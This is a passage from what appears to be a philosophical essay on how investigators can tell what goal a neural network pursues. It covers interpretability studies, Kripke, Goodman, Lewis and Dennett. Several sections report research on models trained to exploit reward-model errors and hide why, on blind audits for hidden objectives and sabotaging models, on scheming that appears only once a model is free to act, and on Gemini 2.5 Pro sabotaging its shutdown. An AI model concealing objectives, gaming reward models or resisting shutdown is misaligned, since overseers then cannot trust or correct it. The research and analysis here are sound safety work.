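| Light signal | 0.2 (not used) | 0.2 |
| Pull of the coin | 0.2, runs past | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, runs past |
| Pull after setting the coin signal to 1 | 1, goes to the coin | 0.2, runs past |
| Pull after setting the light signal to 1 | 0.2, runs past | 1, goes to the coin |

In the light every signal is 1, so both agents go to the coin. They would behave the same in any corridor, but either intervention reveals a difference between them. A natural interpretation is that Agent A wants coins but sees them badly in the dark, while Agent B detects coins well even in the dark but wants only brightly lit ones.

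### A network that adds

Circuit analysis aims to explain the whole computation. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes that a good analysis should match the network at every step, not only in its final answers.

The best-known complete example is Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. The researchers trained the network on about 3,830 of them and tested it on the rest.

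The network adds by rotating. In the simplest version, each unit is 1/113 of a full turn, so 100 becomes an angle of 318.6 degrees and 50 becomes 159.3 degrees. Together they make one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, which is the angle for 37, and 37 is indeed the remainder of 150. The network does this on five dials at once. On dial k, each unit turns the pointer by k/113 of a turn. It then gives every possible answer c a score, roughly

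score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

The cosine is 1 on every dial when c is the right answer. A single dial with k = 1 would barely distinguish 37 from 38, since their scores would be 1 and 0.998. With all five dials counted equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2. (The real network weights the dials a little differently.)

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by replacing parts of the network with the formulas those parts were supposed to compute. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer did not change the network's accuracy. Removing any one of the five dials from the output made the error much larger, while removing everything except the dials reduced the error by 70 percent. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the result as strong evidence for a "completely understandable algorithm".

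The network soon got every training pair right, but it got most of the others wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose sharply. Looking inside the network showed that the dials had been forming since about pass 1,400. For thousands of passes, the network was already building the method that would later work for all the pairs, even though its answers looked like those of a network that had only memorized its training pairs.

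The circuit only partly answers Kripke's skeptic. Checking all 12,769 inputs shows whether the network's answers ever depart from addition, without looking inside it. The circuit also shows that the network isn't looking up answers in a stored list, which could give exactly the same answers. But it doesn't extend the rule beyond those inputs. The network has no input for the number 113, and if an engineer added one, someone would have to choose or train its angles. Composite dispositions were appealing because they handled longer sums in small steps, but this network has no longer sums to which such steps could apply.

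The circuit also does not provide a standard for what counts as an error. When the researchers say that removing the rest of the output made the network better, they mean better at addition. Someone who thought the network was computing a different function, one that matches its actual outputs, would say the same change made it worse. The network was also trained on labeled answers, so it has no goals on Butlin's account, which makes it a test case for rules and only indirectly for goals.

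### Agents in mazes

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside an agent that more plausibly has goals. It was one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, and during its training the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went toward the top-right corner.

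In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, a prediction based on three distances matched the agent's choice 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese." The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, so the cheese seems to attract the agent more when it looks close.

There are 128 grids of activations, called channels, about halfway through the network. The researchers found by eye that 11 of them were active at the cheese's location. To check, they replaced the activations in those channels with ones from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but also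 carry some other information.

Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent the agent to the matching spot in the maze. Moving the real cheese there worked even better, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in places the researchers had not found. This matters for anyone hoping to show that a network lacks some goal, because a search that finds 11 relevant channels may have missed others.

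The researchers also computed how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the difference had no effect. A similar edit made the corner more attractive, and the two edits did not interfere with each other when combined. In Fodor's terms, the pull of the corner does not seem to depend on the pull of the cheese. The reverse is harder to judge, because subtracting the corner edit did not weaken the corner's pull.

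Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several context-dependent goals, whose representations are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable." There is strong evidence that several factors influence the agent, but weaker evidence that the edited channels represent a goal. Subtracting the cheese often has the same effect as hiding it from the network, and raising one activation may make the agent behave as if there were cheese at the corresponding spot. Either edit could change something more like a belief about where the cheese is than a desire for it.

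An agent's plan may also leave its goal unclear. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to read an agent's planned steps in a box-pushing puzzle, and found that interventions changed the plan. But the corridor agent could plan the same steps to the right-hand end whether its goal was the end itself or the coin lying there.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses internal evidence to help distinguish an agent that can't reach a goal from one that isn't pursuing it. In the study, the language model GPT-OSS-20B moved one square at a time through grids written as text. Probes recovered a rough map from its activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal square. Researchers can therefore judge a step against the agent's own map. If the agent has put the goal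 in the wrong place, a step in the wrong direction may still be an attempt to reach it.

The model's actions broadly agreed with its map, but this is weaker evidence than an intervention would give. Recovering the map also took nonlinear probes, which makes it more likely that the probes computed part of the map themselves. Nor does the map explain why, when the grid contained a key but no door, 75 percent of the model's wasted moves went toward the useless key. The model may have had some interest in keys for their own sake, or a habit from the many texts and games in which keys are worth having.

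### Audits of planted objectives

An investigation of a network's goal is hard to score unless the scorer already knows the goal. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by planting a goal in a model themselves.

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. The researchers first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide why it did so. They meant to give it the objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, even when users would not want that.

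A model that had only learned 47 bad habits would have passed the same training, so the researchers tested this model on the five errors they had held back and on new ones it read about in a news article during the test. It exploited both kinds. It did so more when the supposed preferences were attributed to reward models than to mathematicians or academic reviewers, so it probably wasn't just suggestible.

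Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Some could use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features that are easier to interpret.

| Team | Access | Total hours | How it found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, autoencoders | 1.5 | A feature for errors in reward models |
| 2 | Weights, training data, autoencoders | 31 | Odd behaviors, then a similar feature |
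| 3 | Weights and training data, no autoencoders | 10 | Prompts that drew out suspicious phrases, then a keyword search of the data |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Over 70 | Did not find it |

An answer counted as correct if it explained the model's odd habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself as a way of exploiting reward models' errors, and listed more than 90 percent of those errors. Success depended mainly on finding the invented documents in the training data. Team 4 had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure does not show that looking inside the network was necessary. Team 3 had the weights but only talked to the model.

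Even Team 1's quick success is ambiguous. The team found the feature by giving the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviors, but Marks and colleagues later found the same kind of document with an ordinary search of the data for similar text. On some other inputs, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate, the search usually failed and the features did better. This suggests that features can reveal a link between a behavior and its cause that the wording alone does not.

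The researchers define an objective by how a model behaves across many situations, and do not require the model to represent that objective internally. They also note that a model could have learned all 52 behaviors for some other reason. So although the features helped the teams guess the answer, the standard for judging it was the record of how the researchers had trained the model, together with the model's behavior in new situations.

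Later audits have mostly repeated this pattern on a larger scale. (An open-source replication by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) lets others practice on a similar model.) In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in 56 models and gave an AI investigator ten guesses at each. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time using ordinary conversation. Its best tool, which has a helper model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that read or changed activations did less well, and sparse autoencoders were of little help. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a weak model by late 2026, and it often failed to use good evidence its tools produced.

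*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes another blind test, in which a researcher correctly identified three sabotaging models out of five in under two hours by reading examples of their behavior that an automated agent had collected. The agent flagged only one of the three in its summary. None of the three had been trained to hide its sabotage.

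Planted goals may also be unusually easy to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model put its planted bias into words and how often auditors discovered the bias by conversation. A goal that arises on its own in training may never have been put into words anywhere, and auditors would have no training recipe to check their answer against.

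### Whether a mechanism needs interpreting

Some people think findings like these answer Kripke's skeptic, at least for machines. A device that computes quus has to do something different when a number reaches 57. If an engineer traces every step of a network and nothing in it compares numbers with 57, the network is not computing quus. Beckmann and Queloz reserve the term "principled understanding" for a network that no longer relies on memorized facts and has learned a circuit that connects them, as the addition network did.

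But Kripke's point about malfunctions still applies, because even an exact description of the steps doesn't show which of them are mistakes. After 5,000 passes, for example, the addition network contained both a growing set of dials and a large store of memorized answers, and it got most new sums wrong. One could describe it as adding, with the memorized answers getting in the way, or as doing exactly what a half-memorizing network does. Both descriptions fit the complete set of weights that the researchers had for that moment.

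The vocabulary used to describe a network's activations also affects what researchers find. Researchers had thought that networks trained to multiply with remainders used a messy method, because their activations looked messy when analyzed with the waves that suit addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reanalyzed one with waves suited to multiplication and found a tidy method, which turns multiplying into adding exponents. For remainders after division by 7, for example, 3 is 3¹, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so the network can work out 3 × 2 = 6 by adding 1 and 2 to get 3, the exponent for 6. Whether such a network is multiplying numbers or adding exponents depends on what its inputs stand for, and the circuit is the same either way.

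A more practical concern is that researchers usually name a feature after the examples that activate it most, so the name depends on which examples they looked at. Mini and colleagues called 11 channels cheese-tracking because the channels' activations moved with the cheese. These channels might also track a yellow gem, and moving the cheese cannot show whether they do.

Chance makes this worse in large networks. Suppose an investigator has 20 pictures, half with coins, and a million features that each switch on or off at random. The chance that a feature matches all 20 pictures is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so the investigator should expect about one perfect "coin detector" that has nothing to do with coins. Landau and Keren cite a proof that such accidental correlations multiply as models grow. They recommend studying what later parts of the network do with a feature, which an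 intervention also tests.

More pictures and more interventions can correct a bad label, so this problem is much like other problems of limited evidence. It is harder to settle what counts as a mistake, but looking inside the network can help with that too. Millière and Buckner observe that people often excuse errors as lapses of memory or attention, and that such excuses need independent support. For Agent A, that support could come from inside the network. If the agent's signals for pits and walls also fade in the dark, it probably sees badly there, whatever its goal is.

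Agent B's goal is harder to identify. It registers the coin clearly in the dark but gives it little weight. It may prefer brightly lit coins, or it may want coins of any kind and have learned not to trust its vision in the dark. Either kind of agent might multiply the coin signal by the light signal. An investigator could test Agent B in a corridor full of bright fog, where vision is also unreliable. Agent B would go straight for anything that looked like a coin, because it uses only the light level to judge whether to trust its vision. This would favor the first explanation, unless Agent B wants coins of any kind and is a poor judge of when it can see.

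## Using simplicity and naturalness to choose among what remains

Some candidate goals that survive testing seem contrived. For example, the corridor agent may want the coin until 1 January 2030 and the left-hand wall after that. Most people would dismiss this goal, but calling it contrived could mean two different things.

Calling a goal too complex could mean that training is unlikely to have produced it. Simplicity is then evidence, as it is for a detective who suspects one burglar rather than three who happened to come on the same night. It could also mean that simplicity helps make it true that the agent wants the coin, so that if several goals fit every other fact about the agent, the simplest is its goal by definition. The first claim would help with underdetermination, and studies of training could show it to be false. The second is meant to resolve indeterminacy, and it needs a philosophical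 defense.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how hard it is to say what makes a hypothesis contrived. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thing is grue if it is green before some time t and blue afterward. If t is the start of 2030, every green emerald seen so far is also grue. These emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though only the second implies that emeralds will be blue in 2031.

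"Grue" looks worse than "green" because its definition mentions a date, but the date is needed only when we define "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue". Suppose "bleen" means blue before t and green afterward. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before t and bleen afterward", and would think "green" was the word whose definition mentions a date.

Goals have the same symmetry. Let the "coll" be the coin until 2030 and the left-hand wall after that, and let the "wain" be the wall until 2030 and the coin after that.

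| Goal | In ordinary words | In the other vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | The coin | The coll until 2030, then the wain |
| The coll | The coin until 2030, then the wall | The coll |

Mathematical measures of simplicity have the same problem. The most general is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that switching programming languages changes these lengths by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn conclude in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that no fact about which models are simple holds in every encoding. Counting a model's adjustable parameters is no better. The curves y = sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, yet they can split arbitrarily large sets of suitably placed points into two groups in every possible way.

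The symmetry is less complete for a machine than for words. If the coin and the wall each look the same in 2029 and 2031, an agent that pursues the coin can ignore the date, while one that pursues the coll needs some part that registers the date. An engineer can look for that part regardless of what the goals are called. But this depends on the agent's inputs. If the game swapped the pictures of the coin and the wall in 2030, an agent with no clock would pursue the coll, and an agent would need a clock to pursue the coin. The relevant vocabulary is therefore the network's own, which engineers partly choose when they choose its inputs.

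### Kripke on simplicity

Kripke considered whether the simplicity of addition could answer his skeptic and decided that it could not. Simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses if each states something that could be true, but it cannot supply a fact for them to be about. Someone might reasonably guess that the number in a sealed envelope is round. But if no fact settles how many hairs mark the start of baldness, the roundness of 10,000 is no reason to put the boundary there. The skeptic claims that even a being who knew every fact, and so had no need to guess, would find nothing that makes "plus" mean addition.

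Kripke and Crispin Wright also object that people usually just know what they mean, without looking for the simplest account of their past answers. This objection has little force for networks, because an investigator always infers the goal from outside.

The first objection does not apply where there is a fact to find. The corridor agent's weights already determine what it would do on a screen dated 2031, so simplicity could be evidence about that. The objection does apply when two goals fit the same policy, such as wanting coins but seeing them badly in the dark and wanting only brightly lit coins. Before calling one of these goals more probable because it is simpler, an investigator needs some account of what would make it true that the agent has that goal.

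### Lewis on natural properties

David Lewis tried to give such an account in 1983. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Lewis thought that only some properties mark real similarities between things. Having unit charge and being spherical are perfectly natural properties in this sense. Adding is less natural than these, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction". On one reading of Lewis, a speaker means whatever the best interpretation assigns, and an interpretation is better, other things being equal, if it assigns more natural meanings. Naturalness is then part of what makes it true that you meant addition.

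Lewis held that naturalness is objective, which breaks the symmetry between green and grue. He had independent reasons to believe in it, since he used it to explain what laws of nature are. Applied to goals, his proposal would count against the coll. It would also count against "the coin or the right-hand end", so it might also answer the disjunction problem.

Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. This might matter for a model whose goal concerns a score or a proof, though it matters little for one whose goal concerns coins. Merino-Rajme argues that even if naturalness selects the right function, it does not explain why a speaker should answer 125. Others object that Lewis's account seems to give speakers too small a role. If the structure of reality settles what a word means, it is hard to see why speakers have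 any special authority about their own meanings.

A version of this last complaint also applies to networks. Agents A and B both run past coins in the dark. Agent A's coin signal fades there, while Agent B registers the coin clearly but gives it little weight. "The coin" is presumably more natural than "the coin in bright light", so if we choose the goal by naturalness, we conclude that both agents want coins and that something goes wrong in the dark. That conclusion doesn't account for the difference between them. A follower of Lewis could require the interpretation to fit the agents' internal workings too, but then the choice of goal depends in large part on those workings.

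It is also unclear which standard of naturalness to use. People find "coin" an obvious category, but it isn't a category in physics, and by that standard "as far right as possible" may well be the more natural goal. A network might favor neither. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents seem to have sorted objects by which color grid they appeared in, a category nobody had thought to list. If "natural" means natural for people, there is little reason to expect a network's goals to be natural. If it means easy for the network to represent, the proposal is more promising, but researchers then have to find out what is easy for networks to represent.

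### Whether networks favor simple functions

An early and influential answer came from Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They studied a small network with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, functions the network might compute. They set the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. If every function had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead some functions kept recurring, and the frequent ones were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could greatly shorten the list of their 128 outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders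 of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion samples can directly show only about ten orders of magnitude.

That experiment used random weights and no training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained similar networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the other inputs. The researchers weakened some networks' bias toward simple functions by spreading their starting weights more widely. These networks did much worse than the others when the function to be learned was simple, and all the networks did badly when it was very complex.

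The bias has to be enormous to have any effect, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Functions with a complexity of 60 bits outnumber those with 20 by about 2^40, or a trillion to one, so each must be a trillion times less likely for the two groups to be equally likely in total. The bias was roughly this strong in the strongly biased networks but fell short in the weakly biased ones, even though they still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times likelier than average. In these small networks, at least, the bias can cancel a huge difference in numbers, which bears on Arvan's argument that misaligned functions must be more probable because there are so many more of them.

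By 2026, researchers mostly disagreed about what kind of simplicity networks favor. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, finds no consensus on the definition. Simple functions may be those that vary slowly, those that smaller networks can learn, or those with short programs. Paren instead uses "availability", meaning how easily a network learns a feature. In the experiments, a string's label depended on whether a hidden half of its positions contained an odd number of ones, and longer strings made this feature less available. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, coped better than plainer layered networks with noisy labels but worse with long strings. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so their design may not explain the whole difference. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) found that a bias toward simplicity can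 keep transformers from learning the true function when the data are noisy.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the common practice of keeping weights small amounts to a strong preference for short programs. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) questions whether the bias Mingard and colleagues measured represents a universal preference for simplicity, because any actual predictor corresponds to one particular way of measuring length. Both could be right, since a preference for short programs doesn't determine which language they are written in.

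Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a different doubt. Classical theorems show that a learner whose whole class of models is simple will probably do about as well on new data as in training. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single model, so they think that explaining the success of neural networks by "Occam's razor" assumes what it needs to show. To infer a goal, however, an investigator needs a measure of simplicity that matches the network's actual bias. Simple models need not be good ones, since a network that reliably learned a simple but wrong goal would be just as predictable. The disagreement over definitions shows that no such measure is generally accepted.

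### What an extra clause costs

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were choosing the rule p that gives the shortest total description of its training data:

total cost = L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to make up for the rule's imperfect predictions. In a test of this formula, networks classified handwritten digits as above or below 5, and the digit's color was an easier but usually less reliable clue. As the training data grew, the networks switched between clues much as the formula predicts.

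These were classifiers rather than agents, but the formula is also useful for thinking about corridors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "go to the right-hand end" takes 200 bits to describe, "go to the coin" takes 500, and adding a clause that changes the destination to the left-hand wall in 2030 takes 50 more. In each level, the rule has to predict only whether the rewarded place is the right-hand end or somewhere else. If the coin is elsewhere in 2 percent of levels, a rule that ignores the coin does best by giving the right-hand end a probability of 98 percent every time, which requires about 0.14 extra bits per level.

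| Goal | Coin always at the end | Coin elsewhere in 2% of 1,000 levels | Coin elsewhere in 2% of 10,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | 200 | 341 | 1,614 |
| Coin | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Coin until 2030, then the wall | 550 | 550 | 550 |

The dated goal is never chosen, because its extra clause adds 50 bits and improves no prediction during training, when nothing happens after 2030. Quus-like goals in general consist of an ordinary goal and an added clause that never applies during training.

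There are many such clauses, though. Suppose each extra bit halves a goal's chance of emerging from training, and 20 of the 50 bits specify the date. Twenty bits can specify about a million dates. If a dated goal needed only those 20 extra bits, it would be about a millionth as likely as the plain goal, and all million dated goals together would be about as likely as the plain one. But each dated goal also needs 30 bits to describe a clock, a switch and a second goal, which lowers their combined chance to about a billionth of the plain goal's. The case against dated goals as a group therefore depends on those 30 bits.

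That added complexity may be much smaller in a capable language model. Such a model already detects dates and often signs that it is being tested, so a condition like "while the trainers can still modify me" could need few extra bits. Training can also reward a condition directly. Marty and colleagues predict that, given enough data, a learner will abandon a rule that works everywhere for a more complex one that uses clues about which environment it is in, if those clues improve its predictions. A bias toward simplicity is therefore a better reason to dismiss the coll than to dismiss scheming.

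It also does little to help choose between the coin and the right-hand end, since neither goal is the other with a clause added. If the coin never moves, both goals fit perfectly, and the formula favors whichever is simpler for that network to represent. The table lists the right-hand end as simpler, but the coin might be simpler for a network that already had a good coin detector.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* conjectures that agents by default adopt the simplest goal that succeeds in training. It argues that in a space of three weights, a goal that fixes one weight leaves a surface of possible settings, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, and training is more likely to land on the surface. For CoinRun, it compares "go to the end of the level" with the longer "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". But "pick up the coin" also fits the training record,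 and it is about as short as "go to the end". When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agents mostly ran right, which is consistent with the conjecture. The result would be better evidence if someone had first measured how simple each goal was and used that to predict what the agents would do.

### Simplicity and the split into planner and goal

A bias toward simple policies cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same policy. An investigator could instead look for the simplest combination of a planner and a reward function that produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too.

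Suppose the simplest planner-reward pair that fits the policy takes a program of 10,000 bits. With a few more lines, the program can run that planner on that reward, record the resulting policy, and output a new pair, made up of a planner that follows the policy whatever its reward and a reward of zero. If those lines take 50 bits, the new pair needs at most 10,050 bits, so it is almost as simple as the simplest pair. The same method produces a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, paired with a reward for doing whatever the agent does. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few bits, so a coin-hater that plans as badly as possible is always about as simple as the matching coin-lover.

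Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than these. For a human, it would have to record the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. So the reasonable pair seems to contain a lot of information that the policy lacks. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture and give mostly qualitative reasons for it.

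The conjecture is open to challenge, because a reasonable pair can be very complex and still give the shortest description of the policy. If the behavior comes from a certain planner pursuing a certain goal, the shortest program for the behavior may contain both, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. The argument may also prove too much. One could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a single law that lists everything that happens, but few people think this discredits simplicity in physics.

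Armstrong and Mindermann's side can reply that a physicist can predict events without caring how the explanation divides into laws and starting conditions, but anyone who wants to know an agent's goal needs that division. Even if the challenge succeeds, the reversed pair is only a few bits longer than the reasonable one, which is a very small difference to rely on when choosing between a goal and its opposite.

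If the agent is a neural network, we can also require the explanation to fit what happens inside the network. Agent A changes its route when someone raises its coin signal, so a planner that ignores its reward explains Agent A poorly. This requirement rules out some of the degenerate planner-reward pairs, but we could still relabel every internal value with the opposite sign and get an explanation that fits.

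Simplicity can also leave two sensible pairs tied. An agent that takes coins only in the light may want any coin but see badly in the dark, or it may see well and want only brightly lit coins. Each description needs one clause about the light. If the agent also falls into pits in the dark, simplicity favors bad sight, because the other description then needs a second clause about not minding pits in the dark.

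## Deciding what to report when several goals still fit

An investigator who has tested a network, looked inside it and weighed simplicity may still have several goals that fit. What to report then depends partly on what makes it true that a network has a goal. Most of the theories discussed so far look for a fact about the network or its history, and treat interpretation as a way of finding that fact. Interpretationists think that a system has a goal if the best interpretation of its behavior includes that goal, and that there is no further fact to find. *The Inscrutability of Reference* (Williams 2005) describes the same idea about language, on which the best theory of what words mean determines what they mean.

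### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can predict from physics, or from the thing's design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. We can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts a wide variety of a thing's behavior, the thing really has beliefs and desires.

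Dennett doesn't attribute goals to a lectern, because saying that it wants to stay where it is predicts nothing about it that we didn't already know. Someone who has watched the corridor agent run right a thousand times, and concludes that it wants to be on the right, has learned equally little. Attributing the goal becomes useful when it lets us predict something new, such as that the agent will go left around an obstacle to reach the right side.

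Dennett denies that this makes goals a matter of taste. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. If they never think of the broker as wanting to buy 500 shares of General Motors, they miss that countless other finger movements would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, an engineer who calculated the agent's every button press might miss that the agent would reach the same place by many routes.

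He also accepts that two interpretations may be about equally good and better than any other. The tie is then an objective fact, and there is no further fact about which interpretation is right. For an agent that ignores coins in the dark, an investigator who reported both descriptions would give the complete answer.

Dennett expects such ties to be rare for complex systems. A simple thermostat's control mechanism could be attached to a water tank or a train instead, so its states are barely about heat. If the thermostat could also detect people shivering, buy fuel and check the windows for drafts, it would be hard to find another use for it. The corridor agent is closer to the simple thermostat, and a capable language model is closer to the more complex one. But the model's complexity doesn't help an investigator tell a saint from a schemer if the two differ only in situations that nobody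 has observed.

### A coin-slot machine in Panama

Dennett's best-known example of such a tie is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts it into a certain state, and so does a well-made slug (a fake coin). Accepting the slug counts as a mistake only because the machine's designers and owners wanted quarters. Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and composition as a quarter. The machine now serves to detect quarter-balboas, and accepting an American quarter is the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

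The corridor agent could be moved to a new setting in the same way. Its first owners want coins, so it fails when it runs past one. If a second company uses the same weights in a game about reaching the right-hand end quickly, the same run is a success. This seems to leave out the agent's own standard, which a goal was supposed to supply. Dennett answers that there is no deeper standard for machines or for people, whose purposes come from natural selection much as the machine's come from its owners.

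That is plausible for a drinks machine, whose behavior fits both jobs equally well. It is less plausible for a schemer that people use as an assistant, because a goal of gaining power would better predict what it did once it was free to act.

### Charity toward a network

Donald Davidson and David Lewis, writing in 1973 and 1974, asked how an interpreter could understand someone from scratch, a task called radical interpretation. Suppose a stranger says "blick" whenever it rains. The word may mean rain, or it may mean sunshine and the stranger is wrong every time. To make progress, the interpreter must assume that the stranger is mostly right about obvious things, an assumption called the principle of charity. Lewis's version also covers desires, and favors the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable given the stranger's history.

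Charity rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's coin-hater, and is an example of the normative assumptions they thought an investigator needs. For an interpretationist, charity is also part of what it is to have a goal, so no hidden fact is needed to justify it.

But it is risky to be charitable about a network's desires. Dennett starts by attributing basic desires to people, such as survival, food and comfort, but nobody has a similar list for networks. An interpreter who put survival first would have misread Gemini 2.5 Pro's sabotage of its shutdown, which clearer instructions eliminated. If the interpreter instead asks what a network ought to want given its purpose, the obvious answer is whatever its trainers intended. Every model is then presumed to have good goals, which is a bad default when checking for scheming. It seems safer to be charitable only about competence, assuming that a network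 usually does what it is trying to do but not that its goals are good.

### Interpreting language models

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to language models. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power (whether it makes predictions in many different circumstances) and its tractability (how easy those predictions are to work out). "The apple wants to fall" is easy to use but has little power, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple wants to fall. Treating ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, as a table of stored replies predicts its mistakes better than crediting it with beliefs, as someone might after an hour's conversation.

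Modern models do better by these standards. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may write that Lu teaches students and reads French. A full explanation would involve billions of weights, whereas "it believes that Lu is a French history professor" predicts most of the same text. The model can make some errors and still count as having the belief, but if it constantly contradicted itself about Lu, attributing the belief would stop being useful. If it did so on every subject, Lederman and Mahowald say that interpretationists would deny it any beliefs.

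Goals raise the same issue of stability. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think some of the best evidence for interpretationists comes from coding agents that divide a job into parts, test their work and try again when a plan fails. But users set these agents' goals, each session starts afresh, and a slight rewording can change what a model does. Its apparent desires may be a patchwork produced by different kinds of training and instruction.

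They suggest two replies and leave the question open. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another agent was writing the day before. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the varied behavior. A goal found in a chess session would belong only to that session on the first reply, but to the model on the second. A report should therefore specify whether it is about a set of weights, those weights under certain instructions, or a single conversation.

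### What a good fit shows

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, criticizes attempts to turn this approach into a measurement. MacDermott and colleagues proposed one such measure in 2024. It rates a system as directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing for this goal" predicts the system's choices. A mouse in a maze scores high if it heads steadily for the cheese and gets the minimum score if it wanders at random.

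Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Wandering then works as well as any plan, so whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole depends on how the researcher formalizes its choices. They also ask whether an ordinary mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, since all three goals predict the same moves. They conclude that a high score shows only that a formal model fits the system.

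Their experiment on the internal approach is less convincing. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given only the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. They infer that goals are not directly encoded in weights. But very different weights can compute the same function, and running each network on a few examples would probably have revealed its task.

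The point about fit is stronger, though it doesn't show that goals are subjective. Whether a goal fits a model's behavior is a fact about both, just as whether a key fits a lock is. But several goals may fit the same behavior. A good score for "wants the coin" doesn't show how well "wants the right-hand end" would score. Researchers have to score that goal too, and they can only do so if it is on their list of candidates. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject such measures altogether, but they ask researchers to state their modeling assumptions prominently. The list of candidate goals is one of those assumptions.

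### Kripke's community and a network that cannot learn

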